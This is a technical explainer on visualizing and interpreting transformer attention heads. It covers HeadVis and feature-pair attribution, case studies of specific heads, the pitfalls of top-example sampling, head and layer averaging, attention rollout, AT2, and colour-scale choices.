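In HeadVis, an analyst starts with a scatter plot in which each point is a head. The axes and colours can show the layer or statistics that the tool calculates from attention weights, such as entropy. One such statistic, the induction score, finds heads that help a model repeat earlier text. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", the word that followed the first. The score is the average weight on such pairs over a dataset. Lin and Chanin used the score to find a head in the model Qwen 3.5 0.8B that tracks the species name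 "Glenea anticepunctata" through a text. In the version of HeadVis on Neuronpedia, orange lines show where the token under the mouse attends, and grey lines show which later tokens attend to it.

A head needs an extreme score to stand out in this way. Neuronpedia's page for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, *Llama3.3-70B-IT*, offers four statistics (induction, attention to the previous token, entropy and attention to itself) and lists the top eight heads for the chosen one. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total, and the four lists together show at most 32. Analysts can open any other head by number, but nothing on the page would lead them to it.

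After choosing a head, the analyst sees texts from the dataset, grouped by the largest attention weight in each. The published code by Luger and colleagues divides the texts into ten groups, from the highest maximum to the lowest. The viewer prints each text as prose and colours every token by the largest weight it gives to any token, including itself. Pressing a key changes the colours to show the largest weight each token receives. In "The cat sat", "sat" would have a colour value of 0.67 in the first mode and 0.24 in the second. The shading shows where the head concentrates its attention on a single token, and hovering over a token shows the token it attends to.

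HeadVis also lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention on average. It then collects the pairs of tokens for which the head produces the largest output and draws PCA maps of their queries, keys and outputs. Separate clusters in these maps suggest that the head does several things.

### Tracing a weight to pairs of features

HeadVis differs most from earlier viewers in its attribution function. BertViz's neuron view splits an attention score into 64 products that seldom mean anything on their own. HeadVis splits it into pairs of features, using a method Kamath and colleagues developed in 2025. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that a second network has learned to pick out, usually because it corresponds to something recognisable, such as "Zambia" or "end of a line".

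It writes the vector at each position as a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength. The score before the softmax then becomes a sum over all pairs of a feature at the attending token and a feature at the attended token:

score = Σ (strength of feature i) × (strength of feature j) × (the head's weight for the pair i, j)

plus terms for whatever the features don't capture. In this invented case, the attending token has the features "Ivory Coast" with strength 2 and "noun" with strength 1, and the attended token has "Zambia" with strength 3 and "article" with strength 1:

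| Attending feature | Attended feature | Strengths multiplied | Head's weight for the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | Zambia | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ivory Coast | article | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| noun | Zambia | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| noun | article | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The total is 3.0, and the first pair accounts for nearly all of it. A similar calculation shows which features the head copies from the attended token and what they become at the attending token.

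The method explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, as Kamath and colleagues point out. A pair that adds the same amount to every score changes no weight, which can also be true of the brightest neuron in BertViz's neuron view. HeadVis can list the contributions for any other pair of tokens, but the analyst has to compare them.

Luger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that works on rhymes. In one poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The induction score misses such links because it counts only exact repetitions. The attribution paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the information that a line break comes next, as an ordinary induction head would.

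### A head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues examined three more heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, with less certainty about each one than the last. The easiest was the line-width head, which links line breaks, split words and split years. They recognised these three behaviours by reading texts, and few of the texts they saw contained anything else. All three PCA maps showed the behaviours as separate clusters. They were "fairly confident" that the head does several unrelated things.

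The clusters alone wouldn't prove this, because numbers and word endings have different vectors anyway. The head might process both the same way, linking the later piece of any split word or number to the first. Luger and colleagues accept that a PCA map can separate behaviours along directions that don't affect the score, and treat the map as a source of hypotheses. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and see whether together they reproduce the original.

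Claude's tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the other three digits, and the attributions fitted a head that links the two parts of any such year. In a further experiment, Luger and colleagues put one year after another into the same sentence, and the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the texts nor the attributions had shown this limit, and Luger and colleagues don't explain it. The result is evidence against a head that joins the pieces of anything the tokeniser splits, because such a head would treat 1987 like 1986.

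The years from 1987 to 1999 are common in modern writing, so the dataset probably contained many of them. But an analyst looking for strong weights sees the words that the head links, while a year that the head ignores looks like any other pale word.

### A head that selects answers

Kamath and colleagues had earlier studied a group of heads that help Claude answer multiple-choice questions. If Claude is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, these heads attend to the option that carries a feature for "correct answer". The researchers could change Claude's answer by weakening that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. So the heads do this job on this kind of text, but Kamath and colleagues warned that they named heads after their role in the prompt and didn't expect this to be their only role.

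When Luger and colleagues opened one of these heads in HeadVis, none of the texts with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question. They got only a vague idea of what the head did from its attention patterns, which they say is typical of middle-layer heads. The PCA maps showed a single cloud without clusters.

The attributions were more informative. In three texts (a multiple-choice question, a text about classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers), the head matched a feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce that content. The features differed between texts, so the similarity lies in how Luger and colleagues describe them. They also found that the head's key matrix moves the "correct answer" feature close to other relevance features, although all of these features point in nearly unrelated directions in the model's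 own vectors. When the line-width head handled years, the features that ended up close together all concerned years.

Their best guess is that the head has one general job, finding what the text is about to mention again. They "aren't fully convinced", because they had examined only a handful of texts. They also lacked a description precise enough to test. Almost any link would fit "relevant content", whereas a single counterexample would refute a claim such as "attends to the last place name".

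### Cities that don't belong

The third head mostly links places, along with some people and teams. Its attention was puzzling at first because it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for playing for. Luger and colleagues typed in their own sentences and found that the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. They concluded that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together, and called this same-set suppression.

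To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a named country, though one was in another. The foreign city received the most attention of the five from the country's name in 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The queries and keys supported the result. Luger and colleagues took the query for each country and the key for each city from separate short sentences, and subtracted the averages. The cosine between a country and its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. In the model's vectors before the head's matrices are applied, the cosine between a country and its cities was +0.17, so the head reverses the relationship. Because the vectors came from separate sentences, the order of the cities in a list can't explain this.

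Both results show what the head does with countries and cities, but not that this is its main function. The texts from the dataset remained unclear even after Luger and colleagues knew what to look for. Some weren't about places, and in others the head linked places from the same region with no odd one out. The researchers think they have found one part of what the head does.

The link from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a", in the text about Zambia, came from this head. The attribution pointed to a feature for Ivory Coast at the first token and one for Zambia at the second. Besides Zambia, Luger and colleagues tried other names in place of "Ivory Coast":

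| Name in the text | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The last row gives a fairer test of same-set suppression than the full drop from 0.87 to 0.08. A typical African country already lowers the weight by 0.60, although it doesn't belong with Zambia either. Only the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 is specific to Zambia. That gap and the low value for Lusaka both fit the hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why Ivory Coast attracts so much more attention than most other countries.

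Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to find the earlier head that wrote the Zambia feature at "a". They ranked all heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the text. This step takes more work outside Anthropic. The public version of HeadVis lacks the ranking and the box for typing in sentences, and its attributions require a trained dictionary of features. The code is an unmaintained reference version, and users must write the code that connects it to their model.

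### What the strongest examples hide

Sorting texts by their largest weight gives an analyst clear examples quickly, but it favours rare, decisive behaviour over common, moderate behaviour. Suppose that a head runs on 10,000 texts. In 100 of them it links acronyms with a weight of 0.99, in another 5,000 it links verbs to subjects with 0.6, and in the others it stays below 0.6. What the analyst finds depends on which texts are on the screen:

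| Texts that the analyst reads | Acronyms | Verbs and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 with the largest weights | 20 | 0 |
| 20 at random from the top tenth | 2 | 18 |
| 20 at random from all texts | 0.2 | 10 |

The last two rows are expected numbers. The first row would suggest an acronym head, although links between verbs and subjects are 50 times as common. The ten groups in HeadVis help with this if the analyst opens the lower ones.

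The largest weight can also be high simply because a token has few tokens to attend to. In a left-to-right model, the second token can attend only to the first token and itself, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each a weight of 0.5 in every text.

The same problem arises with features, and researchers have measured the effect of using top examples there. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), language models wrote descriptions of features from sample texts. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were more specific but missed more of the texts in which the feature was active, especially those where it was only weakly active. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have revealed this. *DECODE* (2026) therefore divides a feature's examples into four bands of strength and draws five from each.

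These measurements don't carry over directly to heads, because a feature has one strength per token and a head has a weight for every pair of tokens. A similar test would need a written description of what a head does for a grader to compare with texts of every strength. Luger and colleagues wanted to test the answer-selection head this way but had no description of it.

An analyst who read texts from all ten groups would still miss some behaviour. Several heads may perform one function together, each contributing weak links that look like noise in its own plot. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. A head may also attend to tokens by priority, for example to a name if there is one and to a comma otherwise. The links to commas would then look like a second, unrelated function unless the analyst noticed that they appear only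 in texts without names.

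## Averaging over heads and layers

When several heads share a function but each contributes only a weak link, an analyst can look for the link by averaging their patterns. Suppose 12 heads each give "cat" 0.15 of the attention from "sat" in a long text. Each head also gives 0.5 to another token, different for each head, and spreads the rest thinly. In each head's plot, the line to "cat" is weaker than the line to that other token. In the average, "cat" keeps its 0.15 while each of the other 12 tokens drops below 0.05, so the shared link becomes the strongest. For the same reason, averaging hides anything that only one head does.

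### Mean, maximum and sum

For one pair of tokens, let α₁ to α_H be the attention weights from H heads. The two usual ways of combining them are

mean = (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_H) / H

maximum = the largest of α₁, α₂, …, α_H

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) note in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that taking the mean over heads and taking the maximum can lead to very different explanations. exBERT instead shows a sum, and Hoover and colleagues write 4-[1,3,9] for the cumulative attention of heads 1, 3 and 9 in layer 4. For a fixed set of heads, the sum ranks tokens in the same order as the mean, as Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) point out in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*. But each row of the summed matrix adds up to the number of heads instead of 1, so a link with a weight of 0.3 in each of three heads gets 0.9. A weighted combination multiplies each head's attention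 weight by a coefficient before adding. The mean is the special case where every coefficient is 1/H, where H is the number of heads.

The following table compares the three for 12 heads:

| Weights that 12 heads give to a link | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives 0.96, eleven give 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| All give 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 1.18 |
| All give 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 11.52 |

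The mean can't distinguish one head attending almost exclusively to a token from no head having a preference. In a text of ten tokens, a head with no preference gives each token 0.1, and the mean over 12 heads is close to that when only one attends strongly to the token. The overlaid lines of Tensor2Tensor and BertViz have the same weakness, because dividing opacity by the number of heads approximates the mean. The maximum can't distinguish one head attending strongly to a token from all 12 doing so. A viewer that displayed both the mean and the maximum would distinguish all three cases.

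The more heads a viewer averages, the less each one affects the display. In a mean over all 144 heads of BERT-base, a single head can add at most 1/144, or about 0.007, to the weight of any link. A head could shift all its attention from one token to another without visibly changing the display.

The maximum has the opposite fault, because adding a head can raise it but never lower it. Suppose that every head puts its full weight on one of 20 tokens at random. The expected values for any one link are then:

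| Heads combined | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 144 | 0.05 | 0.999 |

The maximum over 144 heads that attend at random would show nearly every pair of tokens as strongly connected. Real heads are more regular, but the maximum still overstates how connected tokens are, and maxima from models with different numbers of heads aren't comparable. HeadVis also colours tokens by a maximum, but it takes the maximum within one head, so the number of heads doesn't affect the colours.

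Neither the mean nor the maximum shows whether a word counted for or against an answer, since attention weights are never negative. Lopardo and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies texts as positive or negative. The mean and the maximum both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but no other method they tried did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only two showed that it counted against a positive classification, and neither of those was based on attention weights. Whether a word raises or lowers the network's output score depends on the value vectors and on what the network does with them later. If two heads each give a word a weight of 0.8, and one raises the output score by as much as the other lowers it, the word has no net effect through these heads. Its mean and maximum are still both 0.8. Lopardo and colleagues proved their results for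 a network with a single attention layer, so they had no layers to combine.

### Why averaging layers mixes different things

All the heads in one layer take the same vectors as input, so a link to "cat" points to the same content in each of them. This content changes between layers, because earlier heads add content from other words to the position of "cat". Averaging over layers therefore combines a weight on the word "cat" with a weight on a mixture of content from several words at the same position.

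Take three tokens, A, B and C, and two layers with one head each. In layer 1, B gives 0.8 of its attention to A and 0.2 to itself, while C attends only to itself. In layer 2, C gives 0.9 to B and 0.1 to itself. C never attends to A, so the mean over the two layers shows no link from C to A. But by layer 2, B already contains information from A, so C can receive that information indirectly by attending to B.

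Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to trace such indirect links. It starts from the residual connection, which adds a layer's attention output to the vectors that were already there. If V is the table of vectors, one row per token, and A is the attention pattern, then ignoring the rest of the layer gives

new V = V + AV = (I + A)V

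where I is the identity matrix, a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It stands for every token keeping its own vector. The rows of I + A sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

Â = ½A + ½I

In a real model they first average A over all the heads in the layer. Rollout then multiplies the layers together, with the latest on the left:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The matrix multiplication covers every route from one token to another. It multiplies the shares along each route and adds up the routes. In the example, C takes 0.9/2 = 0.45 from B's position in layer 2, and B's position took 0.8/2 = 0.4 from A in layer 1. The result for C to A is 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. The full row for C is:

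| Attention from C | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean of the two layers | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

In this case the mean and rollout give C itself the same share. The mean assigns all of the 0.45 that came from B's position to B, while rollout passes 0.18 of it on to A.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same shares as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from one token to another. The narrowest pipe limits each route, so C to A gets 0.4 instead of 0.18. The values from one token no longer sum to 1. Flow is also much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies it by 16.

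### How rollout performed in its first test

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with six layers of eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer is singular, because the subject is "key". The model was 96% accurate and used the vector of a [CLS] token for its answer. To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how far the probability of the right answer changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the attention from [CLS], averaged over 2,000 sentences:

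| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout matched the measured effects far better than raw attention did. Raw attention was almost uniform above layer 3 in the sentences that Abnar and Zuidema plotted, so viewing a late layer of this model would have shown little useful information.

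The first layer complicates the result because its raw weights, which an ordinary plot would show, reached 0.69, almost as good as rollout over the whole model. Rollout's low value of 0.32 in that layer must come from [CLS] itself. The formula halves all the other weights, which keeps their order, but adds 0.5 to the weight of [CLS] on itself, which moves it up the ranking. Abnar and Zuidema also compared rollout only with single layers, so their results don't show whether it beats a plain average over layers, which many users would choose instead.

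Results on other models were less clear. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector, in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to judge sentiment. In the last layer, the correlations on 100 texts were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 between texts. They also masked a pronoun in two sentences and checked whether the attention from the mask matched BERT's choice between "his" and "her". Rollout matched it in "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", but only flow matched it in "Mary convinced John of [mask] love".

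### Objections to rollout

Rollout assumes an equal split between old and new content. In the three-token example, the value for C to A is r² × 0.72, where r is the share that comes from attention. Rollout sets r to 0.5, which gives 0.18. If the attention output were small compared with the existing vectors and r were 0.2, the value would be 0.03. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared this assumed split with ratios calculated from the size of the vectors in 32 versions of BERT and RoBERTa. A viewer could use such measured ratios instead of the fixed half, but it would then need more than the attention weights.

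Averaging the heads before multiplying also weakens indirect links. If only one of 12 heads makes each of the two links in the example and the others give it zero weight, the averaged weights are 0.067 and 0.075. Rollout then gives the link from C to A a weight of about 0.001, 144 times less than before. Keeping the heads separate would avoid this, but a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 12¹², or about 9 trillion, ways to choose one head per layer. *GMAR* (2025), a version of rollout for image models, keeps a single product and uses gradients to weight the heads unequally.

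In deep models, rollout tends to show the same picture for every attending token. Multiplying by another layer replaces each row with a weighted average of the earlier rows, and repeated averaging makes the rows more alike. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this in small transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and other health measurements, each treated as a token. Their measure, the Dobrushin coefficient, is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if two rows put all their weight on different tokens.

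If every head spread its attention perfectly evenly, each layer would halve the differences between rows, and the coefficient after L layers would be 0.5 to the power of L. The measured values come close to this:

| Layers | Measured coefficient | With perfectly even attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At 11 layers, an analyst who clicked on one token after another would see nearly identical displays. The similarity between the columns suggests that the rollout formula, applied to broad attention patterns, accounts for most of the convergence. These rates may not hold for language models, because sharper heads could slow the convergence, and if every token attended only to itself, the rows would never converge.

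The common row that remains still carries information. Biccari and colleagues found that it was much further from an even spread in trained models (a distance of about 0.15) than in untrained ones (about 0.018). They also compared its ranking of the measurements with a gradient-based estimate of each measurement's effect on the prediction. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their top six measurements, against about 8% expected by chance, but the correlation over all 72 was close to zero. They treat rollout as describing only how attention spreads through the layers, because it leaves out the value vectors and the parts of the model that process each position separately.

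In left-to-right models, rollout also favors the first token, which can attend only to itself and so keeps whatever share reaches it. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers gave the first token 0.57, the average that Vig and Belinkov measured, rollout would move 0.285 (half of 0.57) of the remaining share to the first token at every layer. That would leave 0.715¹², or about 2%, for all the other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised users to correct for the number of tokens each token can attend to before applying rollout or attention flow to such models.

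*AtMan* (2023) reports trying rollout on generative models. On pictures, most of the rollout attention fell on the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask that hides later tokens. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune the older one, but the gap is large.

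Rollout also produces the same picture for every possible answer. For a review that praises the acting and criticises the plot, it can't show separately what favours "positive" and what favours "negative". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposes a method that weights heads by their relevance to a chosen answer. It also criticises Abnar and Zuidema for comparing their methods only with raw attention and for evaluating them only against importance scores from the model itself. The second objection matters less if the aim is to find out what the model used, since human judgements of which words are important can't establish that.

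Researchers still use the original rollout formula. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) averages the heads and weights attention and the residual connection equally in each layer, on the grounds that rollout stays close to how information moves through the model.

### Redundant and specialised heads

The best argument for averaging is that many heads seem to be redundant. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that keeping only the best head in any one layer of BERT, with the other layers intact, changed its accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another by less than one percentage point. Accuracy fell slightly for ten of the 12 layers and rose slightly for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The same test on a translation model lowered its score on BLEU, a measure of translation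 quality from 0 to 100, by less than one point for most layers, but by 18.89 points for the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed heads from an English–Russian translation model by learning a gate for each one. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. The heads with recognisable, often grammatical roles were removed last.

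Such results support averaging only if the removable heads are duplicates. If 12 heads all link verbs to their subjects, the average shows that link as clearly as any one of them. But a head may be removable because it does almost nothing, and then its weights only add noise to the average. In Voita and colleagues' model, 38 of the 48 heads in a plain average, or 79%, would be removable.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical analysis, shows how the noise arises. In its simplified model, the number of heads that can be removed without much loss is roughly the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the task. With 12 heads and three features, about nine could be removed. Because each head's weights must sum to 1, these spare heads attend to irrelevant tokens. Variants of the softmax that let a head give less attention in total produced cleaner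 patterns.

A viewer can help analysts find the important heads without merging them, so that each pattern they see comes from a real head. T3-Vis, by Li and colleagues, shows a grid of layers and heads, with each head coloured by its importance for the task. Clicking a head's close icon removes that head from the model and shows the effect on a chosen text. Researchers studying a text summariser examined its heads in order of importance and found that in the top ones, words attended mainly to other occurrences of the same word. "Photo", for example, gave nearly all its attention to other instances of "photo".

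### Selecting heads for each text

Mylonas and colleagues tested whether the plain average is a good default when attention is used to explain how a model classifies a text. They took the mean of the heads, their product or a single head, and did the same for layers. They also tried four ways of reducing the final table to one score per token, such as reading the row of [CLS]. For BERT-base this gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 combinations.

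For each text, a program replaced the tokens one at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the model's prediction changed. It then picked the combination whose scores best matched these changes. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the match rose from 0.246 for the plain average to 0.636 for the chosen combinations. But the program chose each combination by the same measure used to score it, and some of the 784 candidates will match well by luck.

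Comparing the scores with the words or sentences that human annotators had marked as reasons is a more independent test, though it measures plausibility as much as what the model used. A score of 1 would be perfect. For BERT, the results were:

| Dataset | Plain average | Chosen for each text | Chosen once per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.366 | 0.369 | 0.374 |
| Abstracts on cancer | 0.554 | 0.511 | 0.557 |
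| Film reviews | 0.176 | 0.188 | 0.183 |
| Style and emotion | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.483 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.411 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

Mylonas and colleagues found that choosing one combination of heads, layers and token-scoring method for each dataset beat the plain average on all five datasets, though only slightly on three. Choosing a new combination for each text did no better overall, and did worse than the average on the cancer abstracts. Because the search varied all three settings, the gains can't be attributed to head selection alone. The mean over heads agreed best with the annotators in 27% of cases, more often than any single head. This makes it a reasonable default, though another option often agrees better.

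### Learning one coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, isolate the choice of heads more cleanly. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a text influenced a model's answer. It gives every head in every layer a coefficient θ and scores a passage as

score = Σ θ × (the head's attention from the answer to the passage)

where the sum runs over all heads, and the attention is a total over the passage's tokens and an average over the answer's tokens. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the plain average, and then adjusts them to predict what happens when the model can't attend to parts of the text. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a random half or so of the tokens 32 times and recorded the probability of the original answer. That required about 64,000 runs of the model, but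 only once. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

The coefficients can separate links that a plain average scores equally. Among the 12 heads at the start of this section's first table, the plain average gave 0.098 both to the link that only one head makes and to the link that all 12 make weakly. If training gives 0.8 to the head with the strong link and divides the other 0.2 equally among the rest, that head's link scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.77, while the link that all 12 make still scores 0.098.

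Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models, using 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions about texts or summarised them. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B wrote out its reasoning before answering, and AT2 had to identify the parts of that reasoning and of the text that influenced the answer. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell after removing the five highest-scoring parts, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals.

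AT2 consistently did better than the plain average on both measures, and about as well as a method that needs at least 32 extra runs for every new text. The average did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, that model answered a question about an American football match by listing a kicker's field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to these numbers in the text, but the average gave its highest score to an apparently unrelated token. AT2 recovered the relevant words. Its coefficients worked almost as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained them on general instructions instead of the specific task, so the coefficients seem to capture something stable about the heads.

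Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers to questions that depend on two passages among many irrelevant ones. This helped more than choosing passages by average attention.

The largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models, so an analyst can't carry over a rule such as "average the middle layers" from one model to another. A fixed coefficient also can't adjust when a head's role changes with the text. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work with learned gates in which a head's effect depended on the context and on other heads. Unlike rollout, AT2 doesn't try to trace blended content back to its source. If a late head attends to a position mainly for what earlier heads wrote there, AT2 still credits the token at that position, and training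 can only reduce the head's coefficient if this often leads to wrong predictions.

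## Colour scales, hidden tokens and renormalised weights

Once an analyst has chosen a head, or a way of combining several, the viewer turns each attention weight into a colour. The simplest rule makes opacity equal to the weight. *babi_attention.js* does this for the token under the mouse, and BertViz does it when only one head is active. A given shade then represents the same weight in every head and every text.

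Setting each line's opacity equal to its attention weight works badly on long texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.1 in a 10-token text, but only 0.002 in a 500-token text. An ordinary screen has 256 brightness levels, and a black line with an opacity of 0.002 darkens a white page by about half a level.

### How faint a line can be

Colour science gives a rough idea of where a line disappears. CIELAB, a colour scale that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976, measures lightness from 0 for black to 100 for white and aims to make equal steps look equally large. A common rule of thumb puts the smallest difference people notice at about 2.3 units. Applying the CIELAB formula to lines of different opacity gives these differences from the background:

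| Opacity | Text length at which an even weight has this value | Black line on white | White line on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A head that spreads its attention evenly drops below 2.3 units somewhere between 30 and 40 tokens. The real limit is probably fewer tokens, because the rule of thumb describes coloured patches side by side, and a line two pixels wide is harder to see than a patch. A coloured line also contrasts less with white than a black one does.

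A head whose lines are too faint to see may still be doing something. Vig described BERT's head 0 in layer 0 as taking an almost unweighted average of the sentence's words. Many small weights can also add up to a sizeable output if the value vectors point in similar directions. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports a typical cosine of about 0.2 between the value vectors of any two tokens other than the first in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Suppose that 100 tokens have value vectors of length 1 and each get a weight of 0.01. The head's output would have a length of 0.1 if the vectors were all at right angles, but 0.46 if every pair had a cosine of 0.2, even though no single line would be visible.

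As the table shows, the background hardly changes these limits, except that room light reflected by the screen washes out faint lines more on black than on white. But the background does reverse the meaning of brightness. The strongest lines are the darkest on a white page but the brightest in BertViz's model view and neuron view, which have a dark background unless the user sets `display_mode="light"`. Heatmaps can also be misread this way. The default colours of Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, run from dark purple for low values to yellow for high ones, so a reader who expects dark cells to be strong will read the plot backwards.

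The same grey also looks lighter beside dark cells than beside pale ones, an effect called simultaneous contrast. In a heatmap on a white background, a weight of 0.2 beside a nearly black column can therefore look weaker than the same weight among pale cells.

### Stretching the scale

A viewer can make small weights visible by stretching the colour scale. Consider the last row of two heads' patterns on a text of 500 tokens. A selective head gives 0.9 to one token and about 0.0002 to each of the others. A nearly even head gives 0.006 to one token and about 0.002 to each of the others. If the viewer draws only these rows, common scales produce the following opacities:

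| Scale | Selective head: strongest token | Selective head: others | Nearly even head: strongest token | Nearly even head: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity equals weight | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Largest weight in both plots gets full colour | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Largest weight in each plot gets full colour | 1 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Colours run from each plot's smallest weight to its largest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
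| Logarithmic, from 0.001 to 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

On the fourth scale the two heads look identical, even though the strongest weight of one is 150 times that of the other. Matplotlib also scales colours this way by default. To an analyst comparing heads in a grid of such plots, every head will seem to attend strongly to one particular token.

Using the same colour-scale maximum for every head keeps heads comparable, but one head with sharply concentrated attention is enough to make all the others look pale. Scaling each plot separately helps show which tokens a single head prefers, even if only slightly.

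The first row of a full attention pattern from a left-to-right model always contains a weight of 1, so dividing by the largest weight changes nothing. Scaling by the maximum only has an effect if the viewer leaves out that row or if the model, like BERT, has no causal mask.

Scaling each row separately makes it easy to find the token each word attends to most. In the pattern for "The cat sat", the largest weights in the three rows are 1, 0.73 and 0.67, but all three get full colour. The analyst can no longer compare rows by colour, and the shading in a column no longer reflects how much attention a token receives.

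A logarithmic scale shows strong and weak weights in the same picture. On the scale in the table, opacity is 1 + log₁₀(weight)/3, so every tenfold drop in weight lowers opacity by a third of its full range. This makes strong weights look alike, with 0.9 getting an opacity of 0.98 and 0.3 still getting 0.83. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the scale needs a lower limit, and the choice of limit is arbitrary. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the opacity of a weight of 0.002 from 0.10 to 0.33.

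A viewer could instead multiply each weight by the number of tokens the attending token can attend to, which shows how many times larger the weight is than an even share. In the 500-token example, the selective head's strongest weight is 450 times an even share, and the nearly even head's is three times. The same colour would then mean the same degree of preference in short and long texts. For a left-to-right model, the number of tokens would differ in each row.

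### Weights that a viewer drops

Very small weights are hard to see and take up space, so some tools discard them. In their published instructions for supplying HeadVis with data, Luger and colleagues recommend storing only a fixed number of the largest weights in each row, or only those above a threshold, because full tables make the files too large. For a left-to-right model reading a 500-token text, a full pattern has 125,250 weights, and keeping only the ten largest per row reduces that to 4,955.

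How much attention this removes depends on the head. The ten largest weights cover 90% of the attention in the last row of the selective head above, but only about 2% in the same row of the nearly even head. A threshold of 0.01 would remove the nearly even head's entire row, which would then look like a row of zeros. Printing the share of attention that the stored weights cover would let an analyst tell the difference.

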